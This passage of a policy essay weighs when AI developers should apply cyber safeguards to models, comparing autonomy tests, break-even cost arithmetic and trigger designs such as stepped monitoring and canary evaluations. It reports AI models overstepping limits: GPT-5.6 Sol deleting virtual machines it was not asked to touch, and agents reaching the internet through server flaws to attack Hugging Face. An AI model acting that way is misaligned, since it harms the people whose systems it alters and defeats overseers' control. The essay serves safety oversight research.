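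The formula applies only if safeguards do no good when the model lacks autonomy. If they would still avert some harm, d, by stopping hijacked models or short acts of sabotage, the break-even probability falls to (C − d)/(D − d), or about 2.6% when d is 0.5. If d exceeds C, the safeguards are worthwhile whether or not the model is autonomous.

A company would do better to test models for autonomy before deciding which to protect, but only if the test rarely misses an autonomous one. Suppose 30 of 100 models with High cyber capability are autonomous, and the test catches 70% of the autonomous models and wrongly flags 10% of the others. The company would protect 28 models (21 flagged correctly and 7 wrongly), which saves 72 units of cost compared with protecting all 100. But it would leave nine autonomous models unprotected, and so fail to avert 180 units of expected harm. With the other figures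 unchanged, the test would have to catch more than about 89% of the autonomous models to be a better choice than protecting every model.

#### The dispute about misbehaviour

OpenAI could fairly object that setting D at 20 assumes much of the conclusion, because D depends on how likely an autonomous model is to misbehave, and people disagree widely about that. Suppose the safeguards cost $100 million and would prevent half of a $200 billion disaster, the low end of what OpenAI counts as severe harm. All these figures are invented.

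| Chance that an autonomous model would cause the disaster without the safeguards | D | Break-even probability of autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 billion | 1% |
| 1% | $1 billion | 10% |
| 0.1% | $100 million | 100% |
| 0.01% | $10 million | None: the safeguards are never worthwhile |

Two people who agree about everything else could thus disagree by a factor of 100 about how sure the company needs to be.

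But a company that believes misbehaviour is very unlikely should drop the safeguards altogether rather than make them conditional on autonomy, because in the bottom row they aren't worthwhile even for a model that is certainly autonomous. If a company has no useful test and must treat all its High cyber models alike, it should withhold the safeguards until someone demonstrates autonomy only if D is greater than C but less than C/q. The upper limit is about 3.3 times C if 30% of such models are autonomous, and 20 times C if only 5% are. The condition was therefore easier to defend early in 2026, when autonomy was probably rarer, than it is now.

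The evidence about misbehaviour also changed during those months. OpenAI thought its monitoring gave some evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had little tendency towards misalignment. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. In one case from a simulation of internal use, a user gave Sol permission to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking, stopped the processes running on them and deleted working copies of code. The harm was far from severe, and such carelessness may reveal little about whether a model would try to escape. Still, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July also took actions far outside their task to complete it.

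Companies could make some of the disagreement explicit by publishing their estimates. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes using Bayesian networks for such decisions, which combine several uncertain pieces of evidence into one probability. A critic could then see which assumption to challenge. The method can't produce a reliable probability of misbehaviour where there is little data, but it would separate disputes about autonomy from disputes about a model's intentions.

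The company making this calculation bears C itself, while most of D would fall on other people. If it expected to bear only a twentieth of the harm, its own D would be 1 instead of 20, and it would break even only if it were certain the model was autonomous. It could reason carefully and still wait far too long from the public's point of view. This is a stronger reason for outside review than the suspicion that a company will misread its evidence.

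### Designs between the two triggers

A company has options besides ignoring autonomy or waiting for proof of it. The table shows how four other designs would apply to GPT-5.3-Codex at its release in February and to GPT-5.6 Sol as OpenAI described it on 9 July, two days before the break-in at Hugging Face.

| Design | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Presume autonomy until the developer disproves it | Safeguards due, because OpenAI had no robust test | Safeguards due, with stronger evidence of autonomy |
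| Add safeguards in steps | Basic monitoring, and probably real-time monitoring | Real-time monitoring and tighter limits on access |
| Require either High cyber capability or autonomy | Safeguards due because of hacking skill | Safeguards due because of hacking skill |
| Base the trigger on tool access | Safeguards due where staff gave it access to important systems | Safeguards due, including during hacking tests |

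#### Presuming autonomy

Mowshowitz argued for something close to this presumption in February. Under such a presumption, a model's lack of autonomy would still count in its favour, but the company would have to prove it, which would give the company a reason to build the test that OpenAI didn't have.

The company would also need to decide how strong the proof must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized OpenAI's framework for specifying almost nothing about the level of assurance its safeguards must provide, and a presumption could have the same gap. The break-even calculation could supply a standard. With C at 1 and D at 20, the company would have to show that the chance of autonomy was below 5%.

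GPT-5.3-Codex might have come close to demonstrating long-range autonomy. It solved none of the CyScenarioBench challenges, but US government testers saw it make progress for tens of hours. OpenAI would have struggled to reconcile the two results with much confidence.

It would have been much harder to defend a claim that Sol lacked autonomy. Sol solved 7 of the 11 CyScenarioBench challenges and finished the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step range in 7 of 10 attempts. On another range, where every machine had antivirus software, it reached step 21 of 23 in 3 of 10 attempts but never finished. OpenAI also saw it research flaws in real, well-defended software for several days, though with supervision and redirection. These results don't demonstrate long-range autonomy, and OpenAI reported that Sol could not carry out a complete attack on hardened targets by itself.

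#### Adding safeguards in steps

Under a stepped design, any model with High cyber capability would need some safeguards, and evidence of autonomy would determine how strong they are. A company might log and review everything such a model does, add real-time monitoring if it cannot rule out long-range autonomy, and require strict isolation and human approval of risky actions once someone has demonstrated that autonomy. Only the cheap measures would apply widely, which answers much of the worry about cost and about rules losing their authority.

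Ideas from other frameworks could help define the steps. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* notes that Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework has risk tiers for cyber offence and treats novelty, persistence and the extent of automation as possible additions to its threshold criteria. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would use companies' existing thresholds and tests to decide who may access which capabilities. It also reports the view that a capability threshold alone cannot stop AI from going rogue, and that a safe limit must also account for behaviour, society, governance and ethics. Behaviour could help set a step, since a model that often exceeds its instructions deserves closer monitoring. Society and ethics are too broad for an engineer to apply to a particular model.

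In February, OpenAI's after-the-fact review of internal Codex use would have mostly met the requirements of the lowest step. The dispute would then have been whether GPT-5.3-Codex also needed real-time monitoring. Sol clearly would have needed it, since OpenAI could hardly have ruled out autonomy. The drawbacks are that each additional step creates another boundary to argue over, and that a company has to build the stronger safeguards before a model needs them.

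#### Requiring either ability

An either-or trigger would apply safeguards to any model with High cyber capability or long-range autonomy. OpenAI's 2023 framework worked roughly this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarizes one company's framework that lists offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy as separate areas, with further review and mitigations if the risk is High or Critical. In 2025, Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to keep tracking autonomy separately, citing a new benchmark, RepliBench, as evidence that models were nearly able to replicate themselves.

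For GPT-5.3-Codex and Sol, an either-or trigger gives the same result as a capability-only trigger. It would also cover models that can work alone for a long time but are mediocre hackers. Such a model could still sabotage research or delete data using access that staff had given it. According to the Midas Project, an OpenAI model older than GPT-5.3-Codex had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the trigger might have applied before any OpenAI model was High in cybersecurity. An either-or trigger covers the most models and still needs a test for autonomy, but a mistake in that test could no longer exempt a model that is skilled at hacking.

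#### Looking at access instead

A trigger based on tool access would apply when a model with High cyber capability can run code, reach the internet, use credentials or change important systems. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused runs of its frontier models in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It checked each job before letting it resume. In February, to limit misuse, OpenAI had also held back the full API access that would have let customers automate GPT-5.3-Codex at scale, as Fortune reported.

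A company can look up which tools it has given a model, but it has to estimate the model's autonomy. The design also makes safeguards depend on what a model is doing. Customers' copies of GPT-5.3-Codex in the cloud run without network access by default, and a copy confined in the same way inside OpenAI might need few further safeguards. But OpenAI staff used the model to help debug training and manage computing clusters, and those uses would have required safeguards. The July tests in which Sol's agents ran code would also have required them, though OpenAI could have excluded those tests from "large-scale internal deployment".

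However, a list of permissions shows only the access that a company meant to give. In July, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through flaws in a shared server, although they were not supposed to have access. OpenAI's framework suggests a partial remedy called "canary evaluations", in which testers check whether a model can break through simpler, weaker versions of the company's security controls. If it can, the company should assume that the model may also get past the real controls, and apply the safeguards as though the model already had access to whatever those controls protect.
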